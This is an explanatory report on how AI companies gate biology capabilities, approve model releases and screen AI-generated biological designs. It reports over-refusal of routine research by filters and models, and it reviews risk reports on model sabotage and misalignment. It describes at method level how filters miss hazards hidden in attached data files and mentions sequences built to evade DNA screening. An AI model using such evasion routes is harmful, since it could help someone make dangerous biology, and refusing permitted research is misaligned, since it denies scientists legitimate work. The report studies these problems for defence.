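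This signature has consequences. False information is a material breach of contract, OpenAI can withdraw access without a refund, and most customers must cover the cost of third-party claims if someone uses their access in a way that breaks the terms. But the signer, like the institutional contact under the US policy on high-risk biology, vouches for the organisation and its paperwork, not for a particular experiment or answer. The form requires the customer to name a responsible person but does not identify who at OpenAI approves the application.

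OpenAI relaxes the extra restriction on dual-use help for approved laboratories, so the virus question could now get a detailed answer. The model must still block the most dangerous categories, and monitoring continues. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes a similar earlier version of the programme, which allowed more detailed dual-use answers but still blocked anything associated with weapons. The company considered an applicant's biosafety and security controls as well as the intended use. OpenAI separately offers access to GPT-Rosalind, a model built for life-science research, and sponsors its use by trusted developers of biodefence tools, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*.

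Anthropic's equivalent is the Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives life-science professionals access to several Claude models with looser safeguards on biology. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes one of these models as available only to vetted organisations. In May 2025 Anthropic said it manually vetted users exempt from its classifiers, checking whether the organisation was legitimate, whether it complied with company policy and how well it protected information.

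Vetting provides context that a filter lacks, but one approval then covers many later answers, including any requested by a dishonest employee or someone with a stolen password. OpenAI lists compromised accounts and use outside the approved scope as risks among trusted cybersecurity users, and similar risks presumably explain why the biology form has so many questions about insiders. The programme also does little for researchers without the backing of a suitable institution. The forum user who posted the blocking message complained that trusted access seemed to be available only in the United States, or hard for individuals to get.

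### What happens when outsiders test the filters

OpenAI's own figures suggest that very little should get through, since the model handles most severe requests safely and the filters flag most of the rest. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* is less reassuring. SecureBio, an independent biosecurity evaluator, first tested what Sol could do with OpenAI's filters switched off. One task was to design genetic sequences that would get past the screening of DNA orders. The planned release version refused outright, while a version without trained refusals succeeded on most attempts. This is good evidence that the model's own refusal matters, but the test did not measure how well the filters work.

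After OpenAI released Sol to a limited group of organisations in late June, SecureBio tested the safeguards with BioTIER, a set of harmless, dual-use and high-risk biology prompts. Sol refused 66% of the high-risk prompts, while the best systems refuse more than 90%. It correctly answered 99% of the harmless prompts.

The gap between SecureBio's 66% and OpenAI's 94.8% exists partly because SecureBio decided which prompts a model should refuse, whereas OpenAI's filters enforce OpenAI's policy. SecureBio also noted that the replies varied considerably in risk, so the third of high-risk prompts that got through did not necessarily all produce something an attacker could use. Still, Sol's result was low by SecureBio's standard, and other systems did much better on the same test.

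OpenAI reports that when SecureBio repeated the test with Astra, the model refused 82.9% of the prompts that SecureBio thought it should. The share of these high-risk prompts that it failed to refuse was about half of Sol's, but it also refused 4.7% of the harmless prompts, compared with about 1% for Sol.

Wintermute and colleagues tested a different weakness, which is that the wording of a request may not reveal its danger. Fourteen experts wrote 107 tasks for AI agents, which are models that can open files and use software tools. Sixty-one were routine analyses adapted from published research, often full of alarming words. The other 46 were fictional "red-team" tasks that sounded ordinary but concealed a hazard, usually in an attached data file. One routine task was a request for molecules that would bind to a cobra toxin, as an antivenom might. One red-team task was a request for help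 producing an unnamed protein, and an agent could discover that the protein was toxic only by examining the attached sequence.

The researchers ran ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, some with two different sets of agent software. They ran each of the 16 combinations three times on every task. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the concealed hazards. Nearly every combination refused routine tasks more often than concealed hazards. Most refusals came from the companies' filters before the model could reason about the task. GPT-5.5's filter, for example, blocked 40% of routine tasks, and the model itself declined only another 4%. Anthropic's Opus models refused the most on both kinds of task. One of them, Opus 4.8, was the first substitute for Fable 5, so a researcher whose question was passed to it at launch may well have been refused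 again.

Wintermute and colleagues think the filters respond to the surface features of a request. Combinations that refused more routine tasks also refused more concealed hazards, with a correlation of 0.91 (1 would be a perfect match). That fits their explanation, but the same pattern would appear if some companies were stricter than others. The test's design also contributed to the headline result, because the routine tasks contained alarming words and the researchers had kept such words out of the dangerous ones. The results show that someone can hide a hazard from a filter that doesn't examine the data, which is a serious weakness. The test did not measure how often filters miss dangerous requests in ordinary use. Some of the researchers also have a personal interest in fewer refusals. In LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, co-author Patrick Boyle describes his daily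 experience using AI for bioengineering as "one of frustration".

The models did slightly better when the researchers asked them to judge whether a task was safe instead of performing it. GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly refused between 14.5% and 19.6% of the concealed hazards, up from 13%. The filters again blocked so many runs that only a small sample was left, and the researchers call the estimates preliminary. Even at the upper figure, about four in five hazards went unrecognised or never reached the model's own judgment.

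The benchmark covered neither GPT-5.6 nor Fable 5, so it cannot show whether the newer filters check data more closely. Like BioTIER, it scores only the system's response. Neither test measures whether a reviewer would later have noticed the account, judged it correctly or acted in time. A biologist who opened the attached file might well have recognised the toxin in the red-team task. But in OpenAI's system, accounts reach a reviewer after the monitoring software has flagged enough risk, so the biologist may never see the file if the software treats the task as a routine request for help with a protein.

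## Who approves the release of an AI model?

At both Anthropic and OpenAI, the chief executive has the final say on releasing a model. Anthropic's chief executive shares the decision with one other senior employee, and OpenAI's may delegate it. Neither company's board has to approve an ordinary release beforehand.

Because one approval covers every answer the model will later give, the executive has to rely on forecasts as well as tests. OpenAI measured 94.8% recall for GPT-5.6 Sol's biology filters. At that rate, the filters would miss about 50 of 1,000 dangerous exchanges in a year, but if there were only ten, they might miss one or none. Nobody knows before release how many there will be, so the executive has to guess how many attackers to expect.

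A test can also underestimate a model, because users may later find better tools or instructions for it. OpenAI therefore treats one round of testing as showing the least a model can do. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, OpenAI also leaves a margin for doubt, and it has treated models as crossing a danger threshold when it could not rule that out. When tests are inconclusive, the decision depends a lot on who is judging. Anthropic faced similar uncertainty in February 2026, when it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research but conceded that this required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026).

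### Anthropic: two executives approve a Risk Report

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July. Its main document is the Risk Report, which covers the dangers of the company's models, the safeguards around them and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. The report goes through four steps:

1. Anthropic's own experts assess the risks and write a draft.
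2. Colleagues look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence. Trusted outsiders usually comment too.
3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer receive the report with this feedback. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and release.
4. They send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who elect most of the company's directors.

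The Responsible Scaling Officer is the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. The officer also approves individual development and release decisions, interprets unclear rules and receives reports of possible violations.

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, so a model can launch between reports. If the new model is significantly more capable than any model whose risks Anthropic has already analysed publicly, the company must publish a separate analysis, which can be part of the model's system card. The officer must still approve the launch, but the policy sets out the full sequence of drafting, criticism, joint approval and notification only for Risk Reports.

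The board and the trust must both explicitly approve a report when the case for going ahead depends heavily on *marginal risk*, the argument that a model adds little danger because other companies' models already pose much the same danger. This argument deserves extra scrutiny because every company in a race can make it by pointing at the others. The policy does not specify who decides whether the argument played a major role. Presumably, the two executives whose approval would otherwise be enough judge this first.

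Outside review is required only when a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the report's public version omits so much that an outside reader could not meaningfully judge the conclusions. A model crosses that threshold, roughly, if it could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost or if automation has probably helped to double the pace of AI progress.

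Neither condition mentions biology. If a model could stand in for one of the few world-leading specialists needed to develop a new biological weapon, and Anthropic redacted most of its reasoning for safety, the policy would not require outside review unless the model had also crossed the research threshold. The trust could still ask for a review, a power it gained in April 2026. According to the commentator thezvi (2026) in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the trust had not used that power for the August report.

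Even compulsory reviews usually happen after executives have decided. Anthropic sends the report to reviewers within a week of giving it to the board and trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days. It hopes the review will eventually be finished before the board and trust see the report.

Employees provide another check. Anthropic shares the complete report with at least 200 of them, and they can report possible violations anonymously. Complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer must go to at least one board member. Until July, all staff with regular clearance received the complete report. Most now get a lightly redacted one, because Anthropic considers some of the information too sensitive to share so widely in a fast-growing company.

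About once a year, Anthropic also hires an outside party to check whether it has followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were right. A list of lapses that Anthropic published in 2024, after reviewing its own conduct, illustrates the limits of such a check. Anthropic had finished one round of tests three days late, and some of its tests had omitted basic techniques for getting a model's best performance. The first lapse could be found by checking dates. The second was potentially more serious, since weak tests can make a dangerous model look safe, but finding it takes expertise in testing models. Anthropic judged that both posed minimal risk.

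The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer also draft changes to the policy they work under, and the board approves the changes after consulting the trust. Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Some changes strengthened outside control, such as the trust's new right to approve the choice of reviewers. But the February rewrite weakened the policy's central promise. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next danger level. The company now publishes recommendations for the whole industry but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

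Anthropic argues that if a careful company pauses alone, the least careful ones will set the pace of AI development. That is a serious argument, but it changes what the executives approve. They now mostly judge whether benefits outweigh risks, and outsiders can only agree or disagree with that judgment. Previously, the executives certified that the company had met requirements fixed in advance, which outsiders could check.

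### OpenAI: advisers recommend and the chief executive decides

OpenAI runs automated tests on every model covered by its Preparedness Framework and sends the results to its Safety Advisory Group in a Capabilities Report. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a danger threshold, or it can ask for deeper research, such as laboratory studies or tests by outside experts. If the model has crossed a threshold, the group also examines a Safeguards Report before it recommends release, further testing or stronger safeguards.

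The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and accepts the remaining risk on the company's behalf. OpenAI also lets its leadership decide without the advisers, who have no power to "filibuster". This rule sensibly prevents a deadlocked committee from delaying an urgent fix, but it also allows an executive to release a model without waiting for advice. Leadership appoints the advisers and their chair, and decides whether advisers may serve again after their one-year terms. An adviser who often recommends delay therefore needs the people who wanted the release to reappoint them.

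OpenAI's board can reverse a decision, and its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand information. When the board formed the committee in 2024, the committee's members included Sam Altman, the chief executive, according to OpenAI (2024). He would therefore have helped oversee his own decisions. OpenAI later made the committee independent, with Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, as chair. This removed the most obvious conflict of interest, but the company's leadership still briefs the committee on major releases.

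The Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 explains how OpenAI meets its legal obligations in California and the EU. It requires OpenAI to write down why it considers a model's risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning may no longer hold. A later reviewer could compare what the company expected with what happened. For example, if OpenAI had assumed that few banned users would return with new accounts, evidence that many had returned would be a reason to reopen the decision.

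The framework gives much less information about who is responsible. It assigns legal compliance to OpenAI OpCo in the United States and OpenAI Ireland in the EU, and refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for more detail on how OpenAI governs releases. OpenAI (2026) says that older document is still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

OpenAI also accepts a marginal-risk argument, and may lower its own requirements if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first conclude that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its protections stronger than the rival's. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI does not require board approval to rely on this argument.

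### Did OpenAI disband the team that tested for catastrophic risk?

An executive needs good evidence about a model's risks to make a sound decision about releasing it. In August 2026, a dispute broke out over who at OpenAI still produces that evidence. OpenAI's original Preparedness Framework gave the job to a dedicated Preparedness team, which studied and forecast risks and reported to the Safety Advisory Group. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*, reports that the company called the change part of a "streamlining" process.

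OpenAI denied this on 18 August. A spokesperson told the technology news site TNW, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said that the leaders of its research on cybersecurity, on biological and chemical risks and on AI self-improvement reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. According to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), nobody disputes that senior staff in existing teams now handle separate subjects. The disagreement is largely about whether this still amounts to a team.

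How a company organizes its safety specialists affects release decisions more than what it calls them. Specialists who work alongside the engineers may notice problems sooner, while a central risk team can end up writing warnings that nobody acts on. But a biology specialist inside a product team may find it harder to tell colleagues that their model should wait. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, reported that in July OpenAI had also replaced its departing head of safety with an executive in charge of both research and safety. If that executive also has to deliver new models on time, the pressure to release now extends to the people who prepare the evidence.

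Soon after the reorganisation, on 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its unreleased Astra model. It based this conclusion on expert assessments and a few days of tests. OpenAI slowed the model's development, TNW reported, and released GPT-6 Astra in September. This is fairly good evidence that someone could still deliver unwelcome news. But OpenAI had not said who made the August decision, so outsiders could not tell whether the warning depended on the new structure or on people who had learned their jobs under the old one.

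### How other developers decide

In 2025, Google DeepMind published its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Microsoft its *Frontier Governance Framework*, Meta its *Frontier AI Framework* and xAI its *Risk Management Framework*. Companies revise these safety frameworks often, and the table describes the 2025 versions for these four.

| Company | Who signs | On what document | Who can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|
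| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Risk Report | The policy gives the board and trust a veto only when marginal risk is central |
| OpenAI | Chief executive or a delegate | Capabilities and Safeguards Reports, with the advisers' recommendation | Board |
| Google DeepMind | An internal governance body, such as a safety council | Safety case, a written argument that the risk is acceptable | Nobody specified |
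| Microsoft | Executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates | Capability assessment and a recommendation to deploy | Nobody specified beyond general board oversight |
| Meta | A leadership team | Assessment of the risk left after safeguards | Nobody specified |
| xAI | No approver specified; "risk owners" are responsible for particular dangers | No release document specified | Nobody specified |

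A board of directors can normally overrule executives, whether or not the company's safety framework mentions that power. OpenAI's board differs in having an explicit role in safety decisions and a committee that receives briefings. A director at another company who wanted to stop a release might not be told that a decision was pending.

It is also harder to hold anyone responsible when a council or leadership team approves a model, because each member can assume that another has read the biology results. Microsoft's approach makes individual responsibility clearer, but because approval can be delegated, the person who signs may rank some way below the top executives.

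### Microsoft tested GPT-4 before the joint safety board had reviewed it

Written procedures are useful only if people follow them. Microsoft and OpenAI's joint Deployment Safety Board was supposed to review new models for major risks before their public release. But in June 2024 Kevin Roose reported in The New York Times that, according to the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, Microsoft had tested a new version of Bing in India in 2022 without the board's approval. Some OpenAI employees believed that it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released.

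Microsoft at first denied that the test had used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model, but corrected itself within days. A spokesman said the company had run a small test that included results from an early version of the model that became GPT-4. He confirmed that the safety board had not reviewed the test beforehand and said the board had approved it later.

OpenAI's directors had trouble finding out what the joint board had approved. In *The Optimist*, her 2025 book on Altman, the journalist Keach Hagey reports that Altman told the directors in late 2022 that the joint board had cleared three enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for proof and found that it had cleared only one. Hagey also reports that Altman later told Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, that the legal department had said GPT-4 Turbo did not need the joint board's review. When Murati checked,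 the company's top lawyer told her he had not said that.

The India test happened before either company had its current framework, so it is weak evidence about how those frameworks work. But it shows two problems that a new framework does not automatically solve. Microsoft could give users access to a model without the approval, so the process depended on people remembering or choosing to seek it. And an approval given afterwards cannot protect people who have already used the model. A stronger system would make launching technically impossible until approval is recorded, and would treat a small public test as a release.

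Toner's check is more encouraging, because she could correct the claim about the three enhancements using evidence of which of them the joint board had approved. But a record of approvals is of little use if directors see only the chief executive's summary of it.

### What outside reviewers found in Anthropic's reports

The fullest public evidence on how well a company justifies its approvals comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In 2026, its staff read internal versions of Anthropic's reports and published reviews of them. They mostly agreed with the conclusions but often thought the reasons given were inadequate.

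In March, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that Anthropic had generally represented the evidence clearly, although more analysis would have helped in places.

The February Risk Report fared worse. Anthropic had concluded, partly from a survey of staff who used its models, that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from the models automating research. METR (2026) objected that the survey had a small sample, coarse questions and a framing that could influence the answers. Anthropic had also counted one missing reply as a "no", a mistake discovered only through the review. The larger problem was that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research well before automating all of it.

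METR agreed with the report's conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model and the lack of any public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field. Based on the report alone, it would probably have disagreed. Anthropic then planned some corrections, but METR still found, in the updated assessment in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic's executives had therefore approved a conclusion that was probably right, but on evidence that could not establish it. Checking only whether Anthropic followed its procedure would not have caught this, because the experts could have drafted the report, the colleagues commented on it and the executives approved it exactly as the policy requires.

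METR examined two parts of the August report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) considered whether Anthropic's models might cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals of their own. They agreed that the risk was low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". If they are right, the same safeguards would be a poor reason to approve a more capable model.

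In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low for the models Anthropic had on 15 July. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold for automated research. This kind of disagreement matters because Anthropic itself decides when a model crosses the research threshold in its policy, and that decision determines whether outside review is compulsory.

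METR published its two reviews of the August report 14 and 16 weeks after the date the report describes. That was too late to affect the decisions behind it, though the reviews could improve the next report. They cover what models might do on their own and how much models speed up research, but they don't test Anthropic's judgment about biological weapons, which is the closest of its assessments to ordinary dual-use review.

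METR's access improved over the year. The October reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage, though it removed nothing. For the November review, Anthropic supplied extensive non-public data and could redact only non-public information. METR could disclose whether redactions had affected its findings.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic and has no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that its shared research centre also hosts some of those employees. Anthropic's policy bars individual reviewers who have a financial interest in the company, or a family member, romantic partner or housemate who works there, but not those who are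 friends with its employees or share an office building with them. Gyges thinks a financial auditor with ties like METR's would probably have to withdraw.

METR's published criticism is some evidence that it doesn't simply approve whatever Anthropic writes. The objection that METR lacks authority is harder to answer, because nothing in Anthropic's policy required the company to withdraw or restrict a model after METR said publicly that the evidence in the February report was inadequate. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving embedded outside evaluators access much like an employee's. That should help them learn about problems earlier, but it does not give them the power to stop a release.

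### Should executives approve their own company's models?

The best argument for executive sign-off is that it makes responsibility clear. If a release goes badly wrong, the board knows whom to dismiss and investigators know whom to question. A chief executive can also act on a warning by delaying the launch or moving engineers from a new feature to a broken filter, while an outside reviewer can only recommend these things. Someone also has to weigh the danger against the benefits, including what a vaccine laboratory loses when a useful model stays unreleased, and a reviewer who will be blamed for a disaster but get no credit for a useful product has a strong incentive to refuse.

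The main argument against letting companies approve their own models is that the person who signs off gains from a release. A release brings in revenue and helps the company keep up with its rivals, while strangers would bear most of the harm if the model helped someone start an epidemic. According to TNW, OpenAI's annualised revenue had passed $40 billion by August 2026, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. When test results are ambiguous, as they increasingly are, even someone acting in good faith may find the reassuring interpretation more convincing if they stand to gain a lot from the launch.

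Requiring a second signature helps only if the second person is in a different position from the first. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has a separate duty to uphold the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, but when the company updated that policy in October 2024, the job passed from one co-founder, Sam McCandlish, to another, Jared Kaplan. Anthropic's rules disqualify outside reviewers who have a financial interest in the company, even though their opinions are not binding, but no such rule applies to the two people whose approval is required.

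One remedy would be to keep executives responsible for approving releases but let people without a stake in the launch veto them. Anthropic already does something similar by requiring its board and trust to approve reports that rely on marginal risk. It could extend that requirement to any model that crosses one of its thresholds for biological weapons, and OpenAI could do the same through its safety committee.

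A veto would slow releases, and the directors or trustees would still depend on evidence prepared by the company. To use it well, they would need their own experts and enough time before the launch to question the results. It is also unclear how often they would refuse. Neither company's board is publicly known to have reversed a release decision under the company's current policy. This may be because the executives judged every case well, or because the boards did not look closely enough to disagree.

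## How are biological designs made with AI checked before anyone builds them?

The company that makes the DNA performs the main working check. It compares each order with known dangerous sequences and looks at who is buying. Other checks could come earlier, in the design software or at the researcher's institution, or later, in the laboratory, but most of these are optional or only proposed. Many design tools also lack the kind of executive approval that Anthropic and OpenAI use. Once an academic group publishes a tool for anyone to download, nobody can approve or refuse what people design with it.

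If a vaccine researcher uses an AI tool to redesign a protein from a dangerous virus, someone could check the design at five points before anyone makes the protein.

| Point | Possible check | Who decides | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design tool | Screen the design, or limit who can use the tool | The tool's developer or host | Some developers limit access; screening is mostly a proposal |
| Researcher's institution | Vouch for the user and the purpose | The institution, then the host | A proposal, separate from existing committee review of research projects |
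| Finished plan | Screen the whole plan before anyone orders DNA | Software, with people reviewing flagged plans | Released as research software |
| DNA maker | Compare the sequence with known dangers and check the customer | The company's software and staff | Common, but largely voluntary |
| Contract or automated laboratory | Check the design and the client before starting work | The laboratory | Mostly a proposal |

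### Checks built into the design tool

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, has proposed several checks for biological design tools. Its first report on the subject, *Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools* (Carter, Wheeler and colleagues, 2024), recommended pilot projects because few safeguards existed and nobody knew how well they would work.

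One proposal is to screen designs as the tool produces them. Software would compare each design with known pathogens and toxins, then block its release or flag it for follow-up. To do this well, the software needs a list of dangerous structures and functions, which could itself help an attacker. Scientists also cannot yet reliably predict what a protein does from its sequence, so the software may miss a dangerous design that doesn't resemble a known threat.

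NTI also proposed a signed design record. The tool would record what the user supplied, which programs ran and how the design changed, and attach this record to the finished design. A DNA maker that received an unfamiliar sequence could then see what the designer was trying to achieve. Carter and colleagues wanted a trial of whether DNA makers could interpret these records and whether a user could hide a harmful aim among many harmless instructions.

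Some developers have tried leaving dangerous material out of the training data. The developers of Evo, a model trained on genomes, excluded viruses that infect humans, animals, plants and fungi. But removing whole groups of protein shapes from the training data of OpenFold, which predicts protein shapes, had only a limited effect on how well it predicted those groups. A design model may likewise be able to generate the kinds of material its developers excluded.

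Users can easily remove all of these checks from a tool they can download in full, in some cases by deleting a few lines of code. NTI therefore treats *managed access*, which gives different users different levels of access, as the foundation for the other checks. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) sorts tools into four levels of risk. At most levels, it sets looser conditions for using a tool online, where its host can monitor requests, than for downloading it.

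| Risk | Example | Who may download the whole model | Who may use it online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | Predicts whether proteins will interact | Anyone | Anyone |
| Low | A general protein or genome model without experimental validation | Identifiable users with a suitable affiliation | Anyone |
| Medium | Designs variants of a common gene-therapy virus that evade existing immunity | The same users, if they have a reason to use the model | Identifiable users with a suitable affiliation |
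| High | Trained on genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new laboratory data | The same users, if they have a specific project that needs the model | The same users, if they have a reason to use the model |

For the low-risk level, checking an institutional email address may be enough. For the highest-risk level, the host might also check government identification, publications and grant documents, and contact someone else at the institution who knows about the project. The vaccine researcher could probably pass these checks if they worked at a large university. A scientist at a new or poorly funded institution might find it harder, and for that reason one person NTI interviewed wanted a human to assess applicants.

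Developers have adopted managed access more than any other part of NTI's programme, although often for commercial reasons. Google DeepMind lets anyone use a version of AlphaFold 3, its program for predicting protein structures, through a website, but lets only noncommercial users download the trained model. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development, has committed to a managed platform for its own tools.

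Scientific norms discourage developers from restricting access to their models. When *Nature* published the AlphaFold 3 paper without requiring Google DeepMind to release the code, researchers objected so strongly that the company promised to release more of the model. They had good reason to object, since others cannot fully test or improve a model that they can use only through a website. Restricting access also costs more, because a university group that hosts its tool online has to pay for the computers and vet the users, often after the grant has ended, whereas publishing the code costs almost nothing.

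### Asking the institution to vouch for the user

*Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) proposes know-your-customer checks on people who use design tools, because it is hard to judge a design by its sequence. The approach comes from banks, which verify customers' identities and watch for suspicious transactions. Under the proposal, the vaccine researcher would apply to use a design tool through her university. The university would confirm her identity and purpose, and the tool's host would decide which universities to trust. The host would turn away anyone on government sanctions lists or with a conviction for a biological weapons offence.

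The host of a design tool would screen a user's designs. It would probably flag a viral protein, but a reviewer could see that the user had declared a vaccine project and let her continue. If she had instead said she was studying mitochondrial genomes, the mismatch would prompt a closer review. The host would also watch for patterns over time, and a person would have to review the case before the host suspended anyone. Hosts could share lists of banned users so that someone banned from one tool could not move to another.

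This plan sensibly uses information that a sequence does not contain. It resembles OpenAI's trusted access for laboratories, but gives the institution more responsibility for each user. Its weakness is that an institution may want the dangerous work done. Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that a government could set up a front institution, that a legitimate researcher could misuse access slowly and carefully, and that the plan cannot cover tools people run on their own computers. They say hosts could adopt it immediately through their terms of service, but do not report that any has.

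### BioFirewall: a check on the finished plan

BioFirewall is a program that checks a design tool's plan before anyone sends it to a DNA maker or an automated laboratory. Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (2026), in *BioFirewall*, describe it as the first known working version of NTI's proposals for screening, signed records and managed access at this stage. They designed it for edits to the human genome and left screening for dangerous viruses and bacteria to the DNA maker, so it would not be the right check for the vaccine researcher's viral protein.

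BioFirewall examines five features of an edit: the inserted material, its location, the type of edit, whether children could inherit the change, and how much of the genome it affects. A DNA maker sees only the sequence it has to make and cannot tell where in the genome a customer will put that sequence. The location can decide whether a treatment is safe. In gene-therapy trials for an inherited immune disorder, the inserted DNA activated a gene that helped to cause leukaemia in some patients. Most of BioFirewall's checks concern accidents and ethics more than weapons, although the check on inserted material looks for toxins.

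The program handles a plan in this order:

1. It discards any free text around the plan, so a persuasive explanation cannot change the result.
2. Each of the five checks reports how serious a problem it found, which rule applied and what evidence supports the rule.
3. The program combines the risks with the formula 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)…, where each *r* is the risk from one signal. Risks of 0.3 and 0.5 give 1 − 0.7 × 0.5, or 0.65. Adding another warning can never lower the total.
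4. It returns *allow*, *flag for review* or *refuse*. If it has too little relevant knowledge to be confident, it leaves the case to a person.
5. For a flagged plan, the user's status matters. A verified user can receive the design subject to review, while the program holds an unverified user's design. No status unlocks a refused plan.
6. It issues a "design passport", a signed record that links the verdict to that exact plan. In the authors' own set-up, a plan cannot go on to synthesis without a valid passport that says *allow*.

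If the program allows a plan with high confidence, the plan can go ahead without anyone reviewing it. In that case, the passport records an automated check rather than a person's sign-off.

#### How well does it detect toxins?

Ali and colleagues tested a classifier for inserted material on 482 stand-ins for dangerous toxins and 362 harmless sequences. It caught 72% of the stand-ins and wrongly flagged four of the harmless sequences (1.1%). The 95% confidence interval for the share caught runs from 43% to 89%, so the classifier might miss more than half of such toxins or only about one in nine. The interval is wide partly because the threshold for flagging a sequence depends on just four harmless sequences.

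The released version of BioFirewall does not include this classifier. It uses a smaller model and compares each sequence with averages from 15 toxin stand-ins and 16 harmless examples, so users should not expect it to catch 72% of toxins.

A conventional search for similar sequences caught only 21% of the stand-ins at the same false positive rate. The researchers deliberately tested sequences that differed from those in the training data, which put the conventional method at a disadvantage. The comparison shows that their classifier can recognise some less familiar toxins, but the 21% is not an estimate of how well DNA makers screen real orders.

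General-purpose language models were unreliable at this task. Claude Haiku 4.5 allowed all 482 stand-ins, often describing them as proteins that organisms use to fight microbes. Claude Opus 4.8 declined to assess 368 of the stand-ins and 24 of the harmless sequences. If every refusal counts as a warning, Opus caught 83% of the stand-ins and wrongly flagged 8% of the harmless sequences. At the same false positive rate, the researchers' classifier caught 99% of the stand-ins. It is unclear whether Opus refused because it recognised the toxins or for some other reason.

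The evidence for BioFirewall's other checks is mixed. Its check on location gave higher scores to genes that cause tumours when disrupted in mice than to other genes, but the difference was modest. Given a random gene from each group, it would rank the tumour gene higher about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Another check looks for users who split a forbidden plan into several permitted steps. It caught all 120 test cases, but the researchers had built those cases around the two kinds of splitting it was designed to detect.

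#### Why 288 approvals prove little

BioFirewall refused none of 288 legitimate research plans, but this is limited evidence that it won't obstruct ordinary scientists, because the researchers in effect tested only three kinds of plan. Of the 288, 280 were the same request to switch off a gene, with only the gene's name changed. Seven more were requests for large deletions that differed only in length, and the last was for a mouse model of a disease.

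The upper limit on a program's rate of wrong refusals depends heavily on how many independent plans are tested. If the program wrongly refuses a share *p* of legitimate plans, the chance that it refuses none of *n* independent plans is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When it refuses none, the usual upper limit is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. That limit is about 1% for 288 independent plans and 63% for three. Ali and colleagues report both figures and do not claim that either is guaranteed to hold in real use.

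The truth about these plans probably lies between the two limits, since changing the gene does test how well the program handles different genes. But we can learn little from the test about the many kinds of legitimate plan it left out. The test also counts only refusals, so a plan held for review would not count against the program, even if the review delayed a researcher by several weeks.

### What does a signed record prove?

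A valid signature on a BioFirewall passport shows that nobody without the secret key has altered the passport. The program creates the signature by combining the record with the key and calculating a short code. Anyone with the key can repeat the calculation and compare the codes. If someone without the key has changed *refuse* to *allow*, the codes won't match.

The method, HMAC, uses the same key to create and check signatures, so a DNA maker that could check a passport could also forge one. In a dispute between organisations, the signature alone would not show which of them had written the passport. Ali and colleagues say that real use would require a checker who cannot sign, and a key kept outside the screening program. The released version keeps a temporary development key inside the same process as the screen. Its passports include a notice of this, but whoever installs the program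 has to set the system to reject them.

BioFirewall also keeps a log in which each entry contains a *hash*, or digital fingerprint, of the previous entry. If someone changes entry 50, its fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in entry 51, so anyone checking the log can detect the change. But a person who controls the whole log can change entry 50 and recalculate every later fingerprint. They can also delete the last ten entries, and the shorter log will still look complete.

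Adding a secret key to the chain stops an intruder who can edit the log but doesn't have the key. The person who holds the key could still alter the log, and to catch them, an independent organisation would need to keep a copy of the latest fingerprint and the number of entries. BioFirewall can work with this kind of outside record, but the released version does not include one.

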